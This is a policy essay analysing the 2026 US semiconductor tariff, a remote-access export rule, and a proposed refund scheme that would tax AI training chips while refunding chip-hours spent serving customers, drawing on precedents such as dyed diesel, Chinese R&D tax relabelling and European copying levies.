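Both bands have upper limits, and the tariff does not apply to chips that exceed both, according to *The Same Chip, 25 Percent or Zero* (Gastelum, 2026), written for the customs broker Joffroy. A tax on frontier training would hardly exempt the most powerful chips, but this tariff had another purpose, according to *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), an alert from the law firm White & Case. The administration had decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The chips come from factories outside the United States and enter the country for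 a security test before going on to China, and the tariff collects the government's share at the border. The order also rules out drawback, the usual refund of duty on re-exported goods.

Importers pay no tariff on chips for seven uses: US data centres, repairs, research and development, startups, consumer electronics, civil industry and the public sector. *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026), the filing guidance from US Customs and Border Protection, defines these uses. A data centre qualifies only if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data. A hundred megawatts can power about 69,000 H100s. A startup is an "emerging growth company", which US securities law defines roughly as one with annual revenue below $1.235 billion. Research and development includes designing and improving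 new services and processes.

The table applies these definitions to some possible importers of H200s.

| Importer | Exemption that seems to fit | Tariff |
|---|---|---|
| A developer training a frontier model at a new 200-megawatt site | Data centres; research and development | None |
| The same developer serving customers from that site | Data centres | None |
| A new company training its first large model on 5,000 chips | Startups; research and development | None |
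| An established bank running a fraud detector on 50 chips in its own building | None clearly | 25% |
| A distributor sending chips on to China | None | 25% |

These exemptions do nearly the opposite of what someone worried about frontier risk would want. Frontier training qualifies for exemption under two headings, while the bank may have to pay the tax. The definition of a data centre names both training and inference and treats them alike, and its size limit favours the largest sites. The startup exemption could also spare frontier training, because a new developer can train large models for years before its revenue reaches $1.235 billion.

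### Who checks the declared use?

Trump's order left the Commerce Secretary to decide whether importers would need to certify the end use. Buchwald and Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* that the criteria for exemption were unclear on the day of the announcement. CBP's guidance lists the tariff code and duty for each use, but not the evidence importers need. White & Case contrasts this with the older exemption for farm machinery, which requires importers to keep and submit documents that show the actual use.

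In practice, the importer declares how the chips will be used. Importers sign Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), a form that one customs broker gives its clients, to confirm that they understand their responsibilities. The form includes a warning that customs may act against anyone who fails to pay. Gastelum calculates that the duty on a $100,000 shipment is either $25,000 or nothing, depending on the declared use.

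She also says honest importers may get this wrong because the person who files the customs entry does not decide how the company will use the chips. She recommends a statement signed by the person who does decide, dated before the shipment arrives. That could work for a factory that builds chips into robots. It would work badly for a cloud company, because its customers decide how the chips are used and may not have signed up yet.

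By contrast, customs can check the kind of chip from the manufacturer's specification sheet. The tariff's bands use two published numbers to distinguish an H200 from an H100. A tax that varied by kind of chip would therefore be fairly easy to administer, even though the kind of chip is a weak guide to its use.

### What happened to the exemptions

The tariff has barely affected AI companies. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that importers paid little or no tariff on the $143.2 billion of computer processing units they brought into the United States in the first half of 2026. At 25 per cent, the duty would have been about $36 billion. Hsiao credits the data-centre exemption but may overstate its role, because the newest and most powerful chips fall outside the tariff's bands whatever their use.

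The exemption was provisional from the start. The Commerce Department was due to give the president a report on the data-centre market by 1 July to help him decide whether to change the tariff. It had not published one by 27 August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026), so companies planning data centres had to guess whether the exemption would last. Stan also reports an estimate from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents companies that would pay the tariff. The association estimates that removing the exemption would cost the economy $90 billion a year and lead companies to cancel, delay or move abroad roughly $450 billion of planned capacity. The tariff would raise only about $72 billion a year if imports continued at the pace of early 2026. The net loss from a tax is usually much smaller than the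 revenue, so the $90 billion estimate is probably too high or counts more than the net loss.

In late August the administration was considering a much wider tariff. Avcioglu (2026), in *Trump administration weighs sweeping semiconductor tariffs*, summarises a Politico report that it might cover servers, laptops and game consoles as well as chips. Companies could import a certain amount duty-free, depending on how much US production they promised to set up. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* added that the January exemptions for data centres might end. On 2 September Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that he wanted a broad tariff that exempted companies committed to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

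A duty-free allowance of that kind would depend on a company's investment plans, not on how anyone used the chips. A cloud company whose suppliers had promised to build enough factories could import chips for the largest training run in the world without paying the duty.

The plan then stalled. On 26 November, Taiwan's economy ministry said that Washington had not yet put forward the wider chip tariff and that Taiwan had already secured favourable terms in case it did, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *美232半導體關稅？* (2026). A day earlier, the administration had proposed separate tariffs on goods from more than a dozen economies. Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t* reports that servers and chips are again exempt, though technology from China could face up to 10 per cent more. Within eleven months, the government had introduced an exemption for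 data centres, considered dropping it, and proposed another for much the same equipment under a different law. A chip tax with exemptions would face the same pressures.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A newer US rule addresses chips that one company owns and another uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Those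 chips would draw about 1.1 megawatts, roughly a ninetieth of the threshold in the January tariff's definition of a data centre.

The threshold would apply to clusters well below the frontier. Running 8-bit arithmetic at 40 per cent of maximum speed, 750 H100s would need about six months to reach 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than five years to reach 10^26.

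Three features of the rule would help a size exemption. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule adds up computing across "linked data centers" that share resources or workloads, so a customer can't stay under the limit by dividing one job between two buildings. The rule counts what a customer can use, directly or through an intermediary, instead of what anyone buys. It also applies after the sale, so a data centre needs permission if it starts to provide restricted access with chips it already has. Operators already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

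To make this work, suppliers have to find out who their customers' customers are. They must ask whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls the users of a data centre, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A tax office would need similar records to exempt small users who rent their chips.

The rule still has gaps. A customer that rented 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites would seem to stay under the limit at each, yet could run thousands of experiments. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "remote access", and that BIS had previously advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. A court might therefore limit the rule. Congress could avoid that doubt by writing a tax on rented computing into law.

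The rule's new threshold counts all computing, whether customers use it for training or inference. In 2025 BIS had warned specifically about supplying computing to train models for Chinese companies, according to Mondaq. The rule has one exemption by use, for commercial recommender systems such as those of online shops and social networks. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that companies relying on the exemption must report this to BIS. Recommenders are relatively easy to identify because the businesses that use them, such as online shops, are recognisable. The same exemption in a chip tax would cover Meta's video rankings but not chatbots or medical models.

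Checking a customer's nationality is also easier than checking its workload. A company's headquarters rarely move, so a supplier can ask once and update the answer when ownership changes. But a developer with one shared pool of chips can switch them from serving customers to training models overnight, so an exemption for inference would require a record of how the chips were used after the sale.

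## Can the tax be refunded for chips that prove to serve users?

A refund would let the government tax every chip at the same rate at the border and determine later how each chip was used. The owner would get back the tax for the hours in which they could show that the chip had served customers.

A 25 per cent tax on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. Spread over five years, or 43,800 hours, that comes to about 17 cents an hour. If the chip serves customers for 70 per cent of those hours, the owner gets back $5,250. The government keeps $2,250, or about 17 cents for each of the other hours.

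If the refund covers all inference, the result is the same as a tax on training alone. Suppose companies use T chip-hours for training and I for inference, and the tax is t per chip-hour. The government collects t(T + I), refunds tI and keeps tT. A company pays t for each extra chip-hour of training and no net tax on inference. The scheme has the advantages of a training-only tax, but it also encourages companies to replace training with inference.

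A refund shifts the burden of proof from the government to the chip owner. Under a tax on training, inspectors have to find the training, and a company that hides a run pays no tax on it. With a refund, the government collects the tax first and keeps it for any hour that the owner cannot show was spent serving users. To escape the tax on training, a developer has to sign a false claim, which prosecutors can use as evidence.

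The government could also limit the refund to customer serving, as the rest of this section assumes. Research agents, internal evaluations and the attempts models make during reinforcement learning would then stay taxed along with training, as they would under a customer test. That suits a tax aimed at frontier risk, but the tax would also fall on harmless internal work such as payroll.

### Late refunds, idle chips and old chips

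A refund that arrives late is worth less. If the government pays the $5,250 in five equal instalments at the end of each year, and the company's cost of capital is 10 per cent, the instalments are worth $3,980 on the day the company pays the tax. Even if a chip only ever serves customers, its owner loses about $1,270 and so in effect still pays a tax of 6 per cent. To avoid this, the government could add interest to the refund, or let the owner post a bond at import and pay 17 cents afterwards for each hour that did not qualify.

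Idle time is another problem, because customer demand rises and falls during the day. If a chip never trains a model but is busy for only 60 per cent of its life, a refund for each busy hour returns only $4,500 of the $7,500 tax. Dividing the tax by the hours the chip is busy, rather than by all the hours in its life, would return the full amount. But a developer could then report training hours as idle, so an auditor would have to compare the reported idle time with the site's electricity use.

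Developers could avoid the tax more easily by using chips they bought before it took effect. Suppose a developer has 50 old chips and 50 taxed ones, and needs half of them for training. If it trains on the old chips and serves customers on the taxed ones, it gets a full refund and pays no tax on its training. The remedy is to base the refund on the share of the developer's whole fleet that serves customers, so that this developer gets back half of the tax. The fleet would have to include untaxed chips abroad.

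A flat hourly refund also favours training on new chips. In the earlier example, a chip trains for two years and then serves customers for three. The flat rate would refund 60 per cent of the tax, or $4,500, although those three years account for only 44 per cent of the chip's lifetime value. A refund that started at 27 cents an hour and fell to 9 cents by the fifth year would return about $3,300 for the same three years.

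### When the records are wrong

No auditor will classify every hour correctly. Let a be the share of training hours wrongly given a refund, and b the share of customer-serving hours wrongly denied one. If the mistakes are random, an hourly tax of t becomes an average net tax of t(1 − a) on training and tb on customer serving. With t at 17 cents, a at 20 per cent and b at 10 per cent, the net tax is about 14 cents an hour on training and just under 2 cents on customer serving.

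The example with 100 chip-hours shows roughly how much such mistakes matter. It had 30 chip-hours of training, each doing $1 of harm, and 70 of harmless inference. All the inference now counts as serving customers. The table assumes a tax of $1 per chip-hour before refunds and leaves out the cost of running the scheme.

| Training that passes as serving | Serving that fails to qualify | Net tax on training | Net tax on serving | Net gain |
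|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.00 | None | $7.50 |
| 20% | 10% | $0.80 | $0.10 | $7.03 |
| 50% | 10% | $0.50 | $0.10 | $5.45 |
| 20% | 50% | $0.80 | $0.50 | $2.83 |
| 50% | 50% | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.25 |

The best uniform tax gained $2.25, so a refund can be worthwhile even if auditors miss half of the disguised training. The government can partly make up for missed training by setting a higher rate. In the third row, a tax of $1.83 would raise the gain from $5.45 to $6.86. A higher rate can't make up for rejected serving, because it also raises the tax on the customers whose use failed to qualify. In the fourth row, the best rate is only $0.65, and the gain is $3.92.

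If a and b add up to 100 per cent, as in the last row, training chips are as likely to get the refund as serving chips, so the scheme works like a uniform tax but requires more paperwork. The table also treats a as fixed, but in practice a higher tax rate makes each false claim more valuable, so more training would probably pass as serving.

### When a false claim pays

A company considering a false claim has to weigh the refund against the chance of a fine. If the claim is detected with probability p, and the company then loses the refund R and pays a fine F, its expected gain is (1 − p)R − pF. This is negative when F is greater than R(1 − p)/p. With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the fine must exceed nine times the refund to make a false claim unprofitable on average.

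For a false claim on the full $7,500, the fine would have to exceed $67,500, more than twice the price of the chip. For 10,000 chips, it would have to exceed $675 million. A court might impose that on a company that forged its records, but would be unlikely to impose it on one that had an arguable view of what counts as serving a customer. Much of the work inside an AI laboratory could arguably be counted either way, so companies would need a way to get a ruling before they claim the refund.

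The more likely auditors are to detect fraud, the smaller the fine needed to deter it. The fine has to exceed three times the refund if the chance of detection is one in four, but only the refund if the chance is one in two. Keeping records for longer also reduces the fine needed. Suppose auditors check five annual claims together at the end of a chip's life, with a one-in-ten chance of spotting the fraud in each. If finding fraud in one claim leads them to reopen the other four, the chance of catching the company is 41 per cent, and a fine of about 1.4 times the total refunds is enough.

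The calculation leaves out some things that deter large companies, such as the risk that employees might report the fraud or that directors might be prosecuted. It also leaves out that a developer may care more about finishing a training run than about the expected fine.

### Chip-hours, tokens or sales

The government also has to decide which measure of service to base the refund on. Faivre and Cen discuss another AI tax, under which a company could earn credits for compensating artists whose work it used. Credits for the total amount paid would encourage a few large licensing deals, while credits for the number of artists paid would encourage many small payments. A refund for serving users has the same problem, because each measure of service rewards slightly different behavior.

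| Refund paid on | Likely gaming | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours spent serving customers | Relabelling research inference as customer serving | Check the hours against customers' bills, across the whole fleet |
| Tokens sold to unrelated customers | Padded output, or cheap output from tiny models | Set rates by model size, and cap the refund at the tax paid on the chips used |
| Dollars of outside sales | Inflated sales between affiliates, or swaps between rivals | Count only sales to unrelated buyers, minus purchases from them |

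Chip-hours fit the tax best, because the refund can equal the tax on the hours spent serving users. But the evidence comes from the developer's own records, so a developer could report a night of reinforcement learning as time spent answering customers.

Tokens are easier to trace, since customers receive them and often pay for them. But models differ greatly in how many tokens they write per hour. Suppose the government bases its rate on a large model that writes 1,000 tokens a second on one chip. To return the 17 cents an hour, it would have to refund about 5 cents per million tokens. A company running a tiny model that writes 20,000 tokens a second on the same chip would then collect $3.42 an hour. If a chip-hour costs $2, the company makes a profit on the refund alone, even if nobody reads the output. To make the sale look real, it would only need a friendly buyer to pay a small amount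 for the output.

A cap of 17 cents an hour removes most of that profit. Padding could still be profitable on chips that would otherwise sit idle, because running one for an hour takes only about 12 cents of electricity at the prices used earlier. To prevent this, the government could refund the tax only on output that customers pay for, but free users' questions would then still be taxed.

Sales are the easiest to audit because companies already report them, but they are a poor guide to the tax a company has paid. In the earlier comparison, a 12.5 per cent rise in computing costs added 1.8 cents per dollar of Anthropic's revenue and 8.8 cents for an illustrative company that hosts open-weight models. A refund of 1.8 cents per dollar would leave the host paying 7 cents. A refund of 8.8 cents would have given Anthropic $1.4 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the roughly $1.1 billion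 that the same rise would have added to the cost of all its computing, including training, so its training would have been untaxed.

Two companies can also inflate their sales by trading with each other. If two developers each buy $1 billion of output from the other, both report $1 billion of outside sales and neither ends up with less money. Subtracting what a company buys from each customer from what it sells to that customer would cancel out those sales. It would not stop a software company from selling an AI assistant together with a word processor and assigning most of the price to the assistant.

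Chip-hours therefore seem the best basis for the refund, with tokens and sales as checks on the claim. None of the three would stop a customer from buying a model's answers to train a rival model. The government could require large customers to declare such use, and could then deny the refund on tokens sold for it.

### What records can establish

Cloud companies already record who rented which chips and for how long so that they can bill them. Those records are enough to stop a cloud company and its tenant from both claiming a refund for the same hour, particularly if each claim must give the serial number of a chip on which the tax was paid. Sastry and colleagues' ideas for governing AI through computing power include an international chip registry and a requirement that cloud companies and developers report the computing they use for training.

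They also argue that computing power is easy to measure, report and verify. This is true of the amount of computing, but a refund depends on its purpose. A rental bill doesn't record that purpose. A cloud company could ask its tenant and pass on the answer, but it couldn't easily check whether the answer was true.

An auditor with access to the developer's own records could compare the claimed hours with the output that customers received. Suppose customers received 3 billion tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, that output required about 6 × 10^20 operations, which an H100 running at its full 8-bit speed would finish in 83 hours. Chips never reach full speed when serving customers. If honest companies reach anywhere between 5 and 30 per cent of it, the same tokens could have taken between 280 and 1,700 chip-hours. A developer that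 needed 280 hours could therefore claim several times as many without contradicting its customers' bills.

The auditor could narrow that range by timing the same model on the same kind of chip with a sample of typical requests. Another option is to refund only the hours an efficient company would need, which would leave inefficient hosts paying some tax. Unannounced checks on random hours would also help, because a developer that falsified its records would have to keep them consistent all the time.

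Administering the refund requires people who understand how AI companies run their chips. Faivre and Cen see the existing system of independent tax audits as an advantage of taxation over newer forms of AI regulation, but they note that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI experts. Few companies would make large claims, though, so a modest team could concentrate on the leading developers and the cloud companies they rent from.

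Checks built into the hardware would go further, because the chip or the machine around it would keep a record of its work that the owner could not easily alter. Sastry and colleagues discuss "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", which would let an inspector learn something about a workload while protecting confidential information. In February 2024 they thought some computing-based policies were ready enough for pilots and others needed fundamental research. They also warned that badly designed controls could expose personal data and commercial secrets. A legislature would take a considerable risk by writing a tax that could work only with such hardware.

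Even a reliable record of what a chip computed would verify only part of a refund claim. An auditor might be able to tell from it that the chip had changed a model's parameters, which would rule out a refund for those hours. But the auditor could not tell whether the chip was generating answers for customers or attempts for reinforcement learning. To distinguish them, the auditor would need bills and customer accounts that identify who received the output.

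A government could test these methods before relying on any of them by renting chips, running a known mixture of training and serving on them, and giving auditors the records. The auditors' mistakes would provide estimates of a and b. Until someone does this at scale, the 20 and 10 per cent used above are guesses.

### Dyed diesel

Governments have more experience with taxing fuel according to its use. The United States taxes diesel for road vehicles but not the same fuel for other purposes, such as heating a house. A haulier could therefore evade the tax by filling a truck with heating oil. In October 1993 the federal government began to require red dye in untaxed diesel at the point of distribution, so that inspectors could identify it.

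*Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation* (Marion and Muehlegger, 2008) found that diesel sales rose 26 per cent after the change and heating oil sales fell by a similar amount. If the whole increase came from people who had been evading the tax, about a fifth of road diesel had previously gone untaxed. The effect was larger in states with higher tax rates and in states where audits were likely to cost more.

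People should buy more heating oil when it is cold, but sales responded less to temperature before the dye than afterwards, which suggests that much of the oil was not used for heating. Evasion also limited how much revenue the government could raise by increasing the tax. Marion and Muehlegger estimate that a 10 per cent rise in the tax rate increased revenue by 6 per cent before the dye, and would have increased it by 8.5 per cent without evasion.

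The dye did not end all evasion. An earlier version of the study by Marion and Muehlegger reports that sales of kerosene and jet fuel, two undyed alternatives, rose after the change. Chip companies would presumably look for substitutes too, most obviously chips bought before the tax and computing rented abroad.

The weather test could work well for chips, because customers' use of a chatbot varies with the time of day, holidays and product launches. If a developer claims refunds for as many serving hours at 4 a.m. as at noon, and for as many on Christmas Day as on a working Monday, an auditor has good reason to investigate. Such a pattern would not prove fraud, since the developer might have customers in every time zone or sell cheap overnight processing.

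Chips have no good equivalent of the dye in diesel. A litre of diesel is burned only once and stays dyed until then, but a chip can switch between serving users and training at any time. Sastry and colleagues mention physical limits on the links between chips, which might produce a chip that could serve users but not take part in a large training run. However, DeepSeek trained V3 on chips with slower links.

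A dedicated site may be the nearest practical substitute. A developer could register a data centre as serving customers only, let inspectors enter it at any time, and receive a quicker refund in return. The developer would lose the ability to move chips between research and serving customers, which is worth a lot to a company like Anthropic.

### Relabelled research in China

Tax breaks for research create a problem closer to the one an AI auditor would face, because the company decides which of its costs to call research. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies InnoCom, a Chinese programme that cuts a company's income tax rate to 15 per cent if it spends enough on research. The standard rate for domestic companies was 33 per cent before 2008 and 25 per cent afterwards. Since 2008, companies have had to spend at least 3, 4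 or 6 per cent of sales on research to qualify, depending on their size.

Thresholds like these make relabelling very profitable for companies just below them. A medium-sized company with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million needs another 500,000 yuan of research spending to reach its 4 per cent threshold. If it reports 500,000 yuan of office costs as research, its tax falls from 2.5 million to 1.5 million yuan.

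Many companies reported research just above the thresholds. Chen and colleagues estimate that the programme raised reported research in 2011 by 25 per cent at large companies, 17 per cent at medium ones and 10 per cent at small ones. Other administrative costs dropped sharply at the same thresholds, as one would expect if companies had relabelled them as research. Using a model of companies' choices, Chen and colleagues conclude that 24.2 per cent of reported research was relabelled.

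If the same share of AI companies' refund claims were false, more research would escape the tax at companies that used more of their chips to serve customers, because false claims are easier to hide among many true ones. A developer that uses 66 chips for research and 34 for customers would claim refunds for about 45, and 16 per cent of its research would escape the tax. With 30 chips for research and 70 for customers, it would claim for about 92, and three-quarters of its research would escape.

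The comparison is loose, because Chen and colleagues studied Chinese manufacturers under imperfect enforcement of company taxes. But their finding that companies mostly relabeled real costs instead of inventing new ones seems likely to carry over. China's value-added tax gives the authorities invoices from both sides of a sale, which makes imaginary purchases hard to report. Customers' bills could provide a similar check on AI companies' claims about serving users, although they would not cover free users.

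InnoCom requires companies to apply and undergo a special audit, so the authorities can concentrate on fewer companies than if every company could claim a credit for each yuan of research. Chen and colleagues also find that a threshold can therefore encourage real research more cheaply than an ordinary credit where relabelling is common. A chip tax might offer refunds only to companies that use at least half of their chips, say, to serve customers. That would reduce the number of claims to check, but a developer at 49 per cent would have a strong reason to relabel a few research chips as serving customers, and one that used most of its chips for research would get no refund for the rest.

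### Europe's levy on copying devices

The closest legal precedent comes from copyright. Many European countries let people copy music and films for their own use, and compensate the copyright owners through a levy on blank discs, memory cards, phones and similar goods. The seller pays the levy and passes it on to the buyer in the price. An office that buys discs to store its accounts therefore bears the same levy as someone who buys them to copy songs, even though the office does copyright owners no harm.

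The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered that problem in *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España* (2010), a Spanish case about a distributor of discs and media players. It ruled that countries could not apply the levy indiscriminately, for example to equipment that businesses bought for purposes clearly unrelated to private copying.

Three years later, the CJEU considered refunds in *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013). Austria charged the levy on all blank media at the first sale and repaid it in some cases where the buyer did not use them for private copying. Austro-Mechana, which collected money for copyright owners, claimed €1,856,275 from Amazon for the first half of 2004 alone. The court accepted this kind of system if practical difficulties justified charging everybody first and if the right to a refund was effective and not excessively difficult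 to use. It told the Austrian courts to check how widely the refund applied, how well buyers knew about it and how simple it was to claim.

The Commercial Court in Vienna then dismissed the claim against Amazon, partly because most people did not know about the refund, according to DWW's *Austrian court dismisses claim against Amazon for payment of private copying levies*. The decision came from a lower court and was open to appeal, but it illustrates how a legal right to a refund can have little practical effect.

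Later cases dealt with who may claim a refund. In *Copydan v Nokia* (2015), the CJEU allowed a system that refunded only final buyers, as long as sellers were exempt from the levy on memory cards they could show they had supplied to businesses for other uses. Countries could not limit that exemption to businesses registered with the collecting organisation. IPPT's *Italian legislation on fair compensation in breach with EU law* reports that the court rejected an Italian system in which the exemption depended on private agreements with a monopoly collecting body and only final users could claim refunds. This matters for chips because the cloud company usually buys the chip and somebody else uses it, so a legislature would have to give one of them a workable claim from the start.

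France's private copying levy shows how few buyers may use their right to an exemption or refund. The levy raised almost €300 million in 2021, nearly 80 per cent of it from phones and tablets. Alaoui, Maréchal and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Rapport du Gouvernement au Parlement sur la rémunération pour copie privée* that exemptions and refunds covered only about 7 per cent of the phones and 11 per cent of the tablets sold to business customers that year. They put the cost of exempting all business phones and tablets at €45 million. According to the government's reply to Latombe's *Conditions de remboursement ou d'exonération de la RCP*, refunds rose from €340,000 in 2013 to almost €1.7 million in 2022. With around 1,500 claims a year, that is roughly €1,100 per claim.

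The 7 per cent figure somewhat overstates the failure, because some business phones do not qualify for a refund. As the government's reply points out, under French law eligibility depends on how people use a device, not on who buys it, and an employee may copy music onto a work phone. But according to a bill in the Assemblée nationale, complicated procedures also discourage companies from claiming. Alaoui and colleagues recommend replacing some of the required evidence with a signed declaration of professional use, which would make honest claims easier but would probably also help companies that claim dishonestly.

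If AI companies claimed for only 7 per cent of the chip-hours that served customers, the refund would add little. In the example with 100 chip-hours, the best rate would be $0.33 and the net gain $2.49, compared with $2.25 for a uniform tax without refunds. Large AI companies would surely claim more often than French offices do, because they have more at stake. A company could pay for a department of accountants with the $52.5 million it would recover if it had 10,000 chips that served customers 70 per cent of the time.

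A small user, such as a student project or a new company, might rent a chip for 100 hours and be owed $17, and nobody will assemble evidence for that. The cloud company could claim the refund for its customers and lower its prices accordingly, but it would still need evidence of how they had used the chips.

The Austrian case suggests a way around this. The CJEU allowed Austria to presume that individuals bought blank media for private copying unless someone proved otherwise, because checking each buyer would have been so difficult. The ruling concerns a copyright directive and would not govern a chip tax, but a legislature could similarly presume that any customer renting less than 1,000 chip-hours a month was serving users, and refund the tax automatically through the cloud company. Such a customer could wrongly gain at most about $171 a month.

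Larger customers, by contrast, would pay the tax until they proved that they had served users. A developer that wanted to disguise a training run on 6,144 chips as the work of small customers would need about 4,500 accounts. A cloud company would have a good chance of noticing this if it added up computing across linked accounts, as the export rule of November 2026 already requires for linked data centres.
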